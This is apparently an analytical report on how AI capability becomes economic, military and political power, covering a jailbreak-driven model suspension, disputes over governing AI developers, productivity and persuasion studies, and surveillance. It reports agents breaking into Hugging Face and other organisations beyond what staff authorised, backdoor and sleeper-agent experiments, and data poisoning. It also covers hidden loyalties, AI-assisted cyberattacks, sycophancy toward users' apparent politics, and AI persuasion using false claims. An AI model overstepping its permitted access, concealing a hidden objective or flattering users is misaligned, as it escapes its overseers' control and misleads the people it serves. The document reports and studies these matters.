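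Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

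Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers and that Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. Anthropic repeated that test on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. This is the most specific public evidence about the danger, but Anthropic ran the test itself and had an interest in defending its product.

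Some people suspected a political motive because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which lets it tell a single company, without warning or public consultation, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

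The main legal difficulty is that a user never receives the model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An employee who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but a customer only sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back. For the same reason, the department had not treated renting out chips as an export.

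The government could reply that distillation lets users extract part of the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that answers containing information needed to build a cyber weapon could themselves be controlled technology. That argument would better support blocking those answers than blocking the whole model.

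A legal technology company sued on 23 June. A week later the department withdrew the controls, so a court had less reason to settle the question.

### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the order.

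In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks.

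The government could stop the models within hours but could not redesign them. It used the suspension to get Anthropic to make the changes, so the power to stop the models also gave it some influence over how the model behaves. Anthropic might have offered some of the changes anyway, since it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

The order also affected other developers. After seeing what could happen to a company that refused, OpenAI complied with a request from the administration by limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that no rules set out who may switch off a model or on what evidence. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any compulsory licensing.

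### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the American military could use Claude, Anthropic's model, which it had been using since 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either, but it would not let a supplier decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

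Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to put government orders first, but it is less clear that it could force a company to retrain a product.

On 27 February President Trump instead told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* says these actions threatened a contract worth up to $200 million. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which threatened its sales to them.

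Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no basis for the wider measures. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already installed in national security systems.

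In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon believed its contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

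Lin's finding about hidden access and the majority's fear can both be right. A developer may be unable to reach a model on a classified network, yet still decide how to train the next version. Katsas said at the May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different" from what the Pentagon was using. Each time a customer upgrades to the newest model, the developer therefore has another chance to set limits.

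On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination and found the reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

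Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work. Contractors may use it in other work, and other federal agencies can still buy it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is much broader than the two uses in the court cases, so the parties may disagree about what the terms prohibit.

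Anthropic and the Pentagon could each refuse the other, but neither could give the other orders. If Anthropic withheld permission for its own model, the military could still buy a competitor's, and the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic but not get a version of Claude without the limits. Refusing also hurt both sides. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars of business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, which suggests that it could not replace the model quickly.

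### OpenAI's board and its staff

A board can have full legal authority over a developer and still fail to direct it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Outside investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, then offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him.

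More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

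OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman on their own, but to run the company without him they needed engineers and a cloud supplier that they could not replace in a weekend. A developer that could do more of its research with AI would depend less on its engineers, who would then have less power to resist a board or a chief executive.

Anthropic has given a separate trust the power to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold this power through a special class of shares and have no financial interest in the company. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect a majority of a seven-member board. The trustees could therefore have a chief executive dismissed, but the company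 would still depend on its staff and cloud suppliers.

### Agents that exceed their orders

A company's AI systems may not do what its staff want, even when the staff all agree. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what staff had authorised. In one case OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and operated on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests.

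OpenAI's staff had the authority and the means to shut their agents down, but they did not know what the agents were doing. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Someone would have to notice a problem before using the "kill switch" that Lieu, a Democratic congressman, argues for. These incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, in which developers had told the agents to break into computers, so they are weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work.

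### Hidden loyalties

An insider could also gain control of a model without formal authority over it, by giving it a hidden loyalty. Such a model would advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone normally. Someone with access to the training data could add examples that teach the model to do this only in certain circumstances, so that it passes its tests but acts on the hidden loyalty once a government or company relies on it.

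No laboratory has reported finding such a loyalty in a frontier model it had released, but experiments show that parts of the scheme work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked similar bad behaviour sometimes taught them to hide it better.

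An attacker may not need much data to plant a trigger in a model. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed across models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

These triggers are much simpler than loyalty. A loyal model would have to recognise what helps whoever it secretly serves, even in situations its training didn't cover, and hide its reasons from people looking for them. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this in a model as capable as the best commercial ones.

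Auditors have had some success finding hidden aims in AI models. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, like most customers, could send the model questions but had no access to its weights or training data.

Judge Lin wrote that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, the Pentagon would face the same uncertainty with any supplier that does not let it inspect the weights and training data. A developer's executives are better placed because they can order an audit, but the staff they must rely on might include the person who planted a hidden loyalty in the model. They can reduce that risk by keeping tamper-resistant records of every training run and giving the audit to people who did not work on the model.

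## Turning AI capability into wealth and military strength

A capable model gives its holder little power until the holder uses it to get something else, such as income, a working weapon or another government's compliance. Political scientists have long disagreed about how easily one kind of power converts into another.

### Whether power carries over from one field to another

Baldwin thinks no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is in a market. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for leadership of the developing world. He accepts that some resources are useful in more situations than others, and expects information, time and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be among the more widely useful.

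Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military power carries over into other fields in two ways. One is spillover. American protection during the Cold War, for example, made it easier for Western European countries and Japan to trade without worrying that their partners' gains would threaten them. The other is linkage, in which a state asks for an economic favour in return for protecting an ally.

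Art and Kenneth Waltz also claimed that power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones. Baldwin replies that they confuse having more of a resource with having a more versatile one. A rich person can buy more than a poor person, but a dollar buys the same things for both. By that standard, Google's use of AI in dozens of businesses is weak evidence that AI is fungible, because Google has a great deal of it. A better test is how many different jobs a fixed number of chips can do well.

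*On the fungibility of economic power* (Ross, 2018) tests whether a large economy can use trade to win the allegiance of smaller states. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that Germany did this in south-east Europe in the 1930s. Ross objects that German military spending rose by more than 700 per cent between 1933 and 1935, so fear of the German army could also explain the result. He studied East Asian states that depended heavily on the Chinese market while the American navy still dominated the seas around them, and found that they did not move towards China on security. Ross accepts that a rich state can buy military power, so his evidence suggests that wealth converts into weapons more readily than into allegiance. States without a protector like the American navy might have behaved differently.

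AI is arguably more fungible than oil or warships. A warship has little use outside war and diplomacy, but the same AI model can write software, translate intercepted messages and search a network for flaws. Its owner can switch chips between these jobs in minutes.

However, an AI model does only part of each job. A bank also needs its customers' records and its regulator's permission, and an air force needs aircraft. Clancy and Naugle leave these other requirements out of their model of AI competition, which assumes that a country's total compute determines its national power in AI. Results also depend on the staff who use the AI. Anthropic found that people's success with its programming agent, Claude Code, depended on how well they understood the problem rather than on whether they had trained as programmers. The finding is more credible because Anthropic sells the agent and could have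 claimed that it replaces experts.

### From use to output

AI makes a government richer when companies use a model to increase their output, keep some of the gain as profit, and pay part of that profit in tax. Some of the gain is lost at each step.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their company was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. About a fifth of all respondents said running costs limited how much AI they used. Adoption is also uneven among social scientists. In an Anthropic survey, 20 per cent of them used coding agents, and those at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others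 to do so.

The best evidence on how AI use affects output comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

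| Stage of production | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So an increase of 180 per cent in commits became an increase of 30 per cent in finished versions. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the work that people still do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally, an assumption made here for simplicity, the relationship is

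output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of work AI supplies and H is the human effort spent reviewing that work, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Increasing A without limit raises it by only 26 per cent, because reviewers can't keep up. Doubling both A and H doubles output.

Users also have to want the extra software. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

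The study can't measure code quality directly, and it misses software that companies write for their own use. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched developers on their earlier activity. They also ran the same test on tools without AI and found no similar jump. Demirer and colleagues note that AI agents reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19 per cent in an earlier randomised trial. Agents have improved since then, but the gap between the two results is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gain.

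### From output to profit and tax

In the McKinsey survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share has not changed in a year, although more large companies are scaling agents. The share of "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and call its effect significant, also stayed at about 6 per cent.

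These figures don't prove that profits from AI have stopped growing, because a company that gained $1 million last year and $50 million this year counts once in each survey. The answers are also respondents' own judgements, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI. But if profits were growing quickly across the economy, the share of high performers would probably have risen.

Higher output may not bring higher profit, partly because of competition. If every insurer processes claims more cheaply, each has to cut its prices to keep its customers, who then receive most of the benefit. Some companies also gain at the expense of others. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents, and each such decision is a lost sale for a software company.

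AI developers' revenue is clearer evidence of what customers will pay. According to company statements and press reports, OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion and Anthropic with about $9 billion, and both have grown quickly since. (Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) But this revenue is a cost to customers, so adding it to their gains counts the same value twice. Developers also pay much of it to cloud companies and chipmakers, so the profit may appear in another company's accounts or another country's tax returns.

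An example shows how much can be lost in turning AI capability into wealth. Suppose a country's software industry produces $100 billion a year, developers responsible for 60 per cent of that adopt AI, and their output rises by 30 per cent, as releases did in the GitHub study. The other numbers are invented.

1. Output rises by $18 billion.
2. The companies pay $4 billion to a foreign AI developer, which leaves $14 billion.
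3. Competition passes half of that to customers as lower prices, which leaves $7 billion of profit.
4. The companies report a third of the profit in countries with lower taxes, which leaves about $4.7 billion.
5. A 25 per cent tax on profits raises about $1.2 billion.

The government receives about 7 per cent of the increase in output. The country as a whole gains more, because domestic customers benefit from lower prices and the government can tax some of what they spend. If the AI developer were a domestic company, the $4 billion would also stay in the country, except for the part spent on foreign chips.

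### Cyber operations

Hacking needs few resources besides the model, because the target is also a computer system. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. The attackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

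The UK's AI Security Institute measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from scouting the network to taking it over, which would take a human expert well over ten hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, had averaged fewer than two, though with a tenth of the token budget.

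Three successes in ten attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The range also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Attackers can try again, and at a 30 per cent success rate, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders.

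The April results probably understate what the best agents can do now, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, a real company, and Anthropic has released the newer Mythos 5.

Even if AI agents can break into networks, a state's officials still have to know which networks matter, read what the agents steal and decide what to do with it. If the state uses threats to force a rival to change its policy, the rival may doubt them or retaliate, a problem Sechser and Fuhrmann found with nuclear threats. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so a cyber advantage may be large for a few weeks and then shrink.

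### Forces that need hardware and training

Some of the clearest evidence that AI can change results on a battlefield comes from Ukraine. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot in the last few hundred metres of its flight, so Ukrainian companies fitted drones with software that locks onto a target and steers towards it without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of nearly seven.

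That estimate depends on the type of drone and the strength of the jamming, so it may not apply elsewhere. The software runs on small, cheap chips aboard the drone and has little in common with a frontier model. An army with few drones and pilots would gain little from this software, even if it had the best language model.

The American military has used frontier models mainly to process information. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the model's role remains unclear. The Washington Post reported that in the Iran war, Claude ran inside Maven, a military system that combines intelligence from many sources, and helped suggest and rank targets. Aircraft and missiles then carried out the strikes, so a country without them would have had little use for the same list of targets. Neither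 report establishes how much Claude improved the forces' performance.

Generating targets faster can also make human checking the bottleneck, as faster programming did in software. Suppose a system proposes 500 targets a day and ten officers can each properly check 20 a day. The commander can strike the 200 checked targets, or strike more and accept a higher risk of hitting civilians. Training more officers takes much longer than adding chips.

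Armed forces also need doctrine, meaning agreed methods of fighting, to get the most from new equipment. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany but lost in six weeks. The Germans massed their tanks in armoured divisions and linked them by radio, while the French spread many of theirs among the infantry. Armed forces also need to learn how to use AI. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff when it opened in December 2025. Opening the accounts was quick, but commanders still have to work out which decisions the model should inform and practise working with it.

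Governments also have to obtain the capability from companies. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. He considers the Chinese state's close relationship with technology companies an advantage, because the Communist Party can direct civilian technology to the army. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports his point that this relationship is less settled in the United States. But the Party can only supply the army with models and chips that Chinese companies have, and most of the best ones are American.

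### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that invents a technology often gains less than the one that uses it most widely. He thinks general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing matter more than new industries in explaining how one power overtakes another. The benefits of these technologies arrive over decades and go to the country that spreads them through the most industries. On the older view, a country rises by dominating the newest industries and taking most of their profits during a short period.

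Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of American machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. This spread depended on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many people expected its economy to overtake America's too, but it did not. In Ding's account, the United States stayed ahead because it trained far more software engineers and spread computers more widely.

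According to the theory, how many companies and workers can use a good AI model matters more than who has the best one. Ding has argued that analysts overrate China because they measure its inventions, while it is much weaker at spreading them. The theory is also encouraging for countries without frontier developers. Segal writes that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

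The theory rests on a small number of cases, and the countries compared in each case also differed in size, resources and politics. It explains long-term economic growth better than sudden military advantages. The atomic bomb gave the United States a weapon that no other country had, without first changing American industry. A model that finds flaws in a rival's networks could similarly provide a military advantage within days of its release.

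### AI that deploys itself

New technologies have usually spread slowly because people had to reorganise their work around them. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. Owners had built factories around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building.

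AI might spread faster because it can do some of the reorganising. An agent can read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to old databases, test the result and explain it to the staff. *Agentic Much?* (Hora and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how coding agents went very quickly from a new kind of tool to practical use in the first half of 2025. Companies that build their own software with such agents are already using AI to computerise more of their business. Demirer and colleagues also find signs that agents help at later stages of production, whereas autocomplete helped only with writing code. If agents took over reviewing and releasing code as well, the 26 per cent limit in the earlier example would disappear.

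Programming is a favourable case, though, because developers can install a tool without waiting for a regulator and quickly test whether code works. A hospital that wants an agent to prescribe drugs has to decide who is liable for mistakes, however good the model is. An agent can design a factory's new layout in an afternoon, but builders still have to move the machines.

The faster countries can deploy AI, the more a lead in inventing it is worth, unless the leader sells the capability abroad as soon as it has it. Suppose the leading country develops a capability seven months before its rival, about the average American lead over China, but takes six years to spread it through its economy, while the rival takes three. The rival finishes after 43 months and the leader after 72, which fits Ding's theory. If self-deploying AI makes both countries twelve times faster, the leader finishes after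 six months and the rival after ten, even though the rival still spreads the technology twice as fast.

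## Turning AI capability into influence over opinion and government

The holder of an AI system can gain political influence in four main ways: by persuading people one at a time, deciding what millions see by default, learning what opponents are doing, and gaining leverage over officials who need its technology or money.

### Persuading people one at a time

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 paid online participants held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. The table shows how much their agreement changed compared with that of people who had chatted about a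 non-political topic.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

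The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

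In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants had volunteered to talk to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to people who would avoid such a conversation or who are hearing from a friend.

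A slightly weaker model would probably persuade almost as well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which persuasion depended more on how rich in facts a model's answers were than on the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the person. Results on tailoring are mixed, though, and at least one study found that it helped considerably.

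### From an experiment to an election

A campaign has to get voters' attention before it can change their minds, but experiments skip that step by paying people to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include it by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a political chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes.

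Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The advertising figure assumes that only 1 per cent of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life, which was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer, 14 per cent, would cut the cost of advertising to about $7. They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect. They acknowledge both choices, but together these make it impossible to say which method is cheaper. Their models were also older than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and persuaded people only about as well as campaign advertisements did.

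Rival campaigns also try to persuade voters. Suppose one campaign uses AI, the other uses human canvassers, and each talks to 1 per cent of voters. If the 1.5-point difference that Hackenburg and colleagues measured months later carried over fully into votes, the AI campaign would gain 1.5 votes per 10,000 voters. If both campaigns used equally good AI, their efforts would roughly cancel out.

According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely even ten times more persuasive than average. A company whose assistant people use every day therefore already has reach that a campaign would have to buy.

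### What people see by default

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). No political campaign reaches an audience of that size, though the figures count different things and neither measures how many people ask about politics.

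An AI system's defaults can change users' opinions without their noticing. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that made biased suggestions, and their own views moved towards the assistant's, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Scientific American reports that most participants did not think the suggestions were biased, and that warning them made no difference.

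Warnings may work better when people know they are in an argument. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was biased, based on 2,144 Americans who discussed economic policy with it. An owner who wants to influence the public therefore has reason to keep any slant small.

The best field evidence concerns an older kind of default, the social media feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made users 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. It did not change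 which party they identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activists it had shown them. A default feed can therefore keep influencing users after they leave it. But only a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who have rejected the default may react differently from everyone else. The result also does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, chose the slant. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before he bought the company.

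Developers of AI assistants make very different choices about how their systems handle politics. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and randomly varied the user's apparent politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, Google's Gemma refused to take a position, and Anthropic's Claude answered 35 per cent of strongly conservative users but almost nobody else. xAI's Grok agreed only with conservatives. An earlier version of Grok had agreed with liberals too, and xAI could make that change without telling its users. Refusals also shape what people learn. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 per cent in English.

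An assistant that agrees with everyone may strengthen people's existing views, but it doesn't let its owner move public opinion in one direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models normally answered more like Democrats than Republicans. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved 28 to 62 percentage points to the right.

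Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can influence a contest even when both sides have equal access to its model, by deciding which positions the model will argue for. That influence depends on having many users with no easy alternative. If ChatGPT refused to help one party, the party could switch to another model within a day. But most people who read an AI summary above their search results would never compare it with another.

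### Surveillance and what it takes to use it

Watching a population used to take a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff in 1989 and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million. Language models can do much of the reading. If ten million people each write 2,000 words a day, a police force would need about 167,000 full-time staff reading 250 words a minute to keep up. A model priced at $0.10 per million tokens could read it all for less than $3,000 a day.

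Acting on the results is harder. Suppose 1,000 of those ten million people are organising protests, and the model classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It would find 990 of the organisers but also flag about 100,000 other people, so officers would have to investigate roughly a hundred people for each organiser they found. A better model would reduce the false alarms. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can skip the investigations, so it gains more power from the same system than a government that has to convince a court.

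Some evidence from China suggests that surveillance suppresses protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched records of unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more systems after protests, and places that had bought more later had fewer protests in weather that normally encourages them. Facial recognition usually comes with more cameras and officers, so the software may not explain the whole effect.

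Surveillance systems do not need a frontier model. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on Meta's open-weight Llama. Access to messages and cameras is harder to get than a suitable model. A government can demand that access by law, while a company gets it only from its own users.

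### Campaign money

The main American dispute over AI regulation is whether Congress should replace state laws with one national set of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California and New York then passed safety laws for frontier developers, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had not passed a national AI law by the November 2026 elections.

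Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light national rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter regulation. Its group Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

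| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

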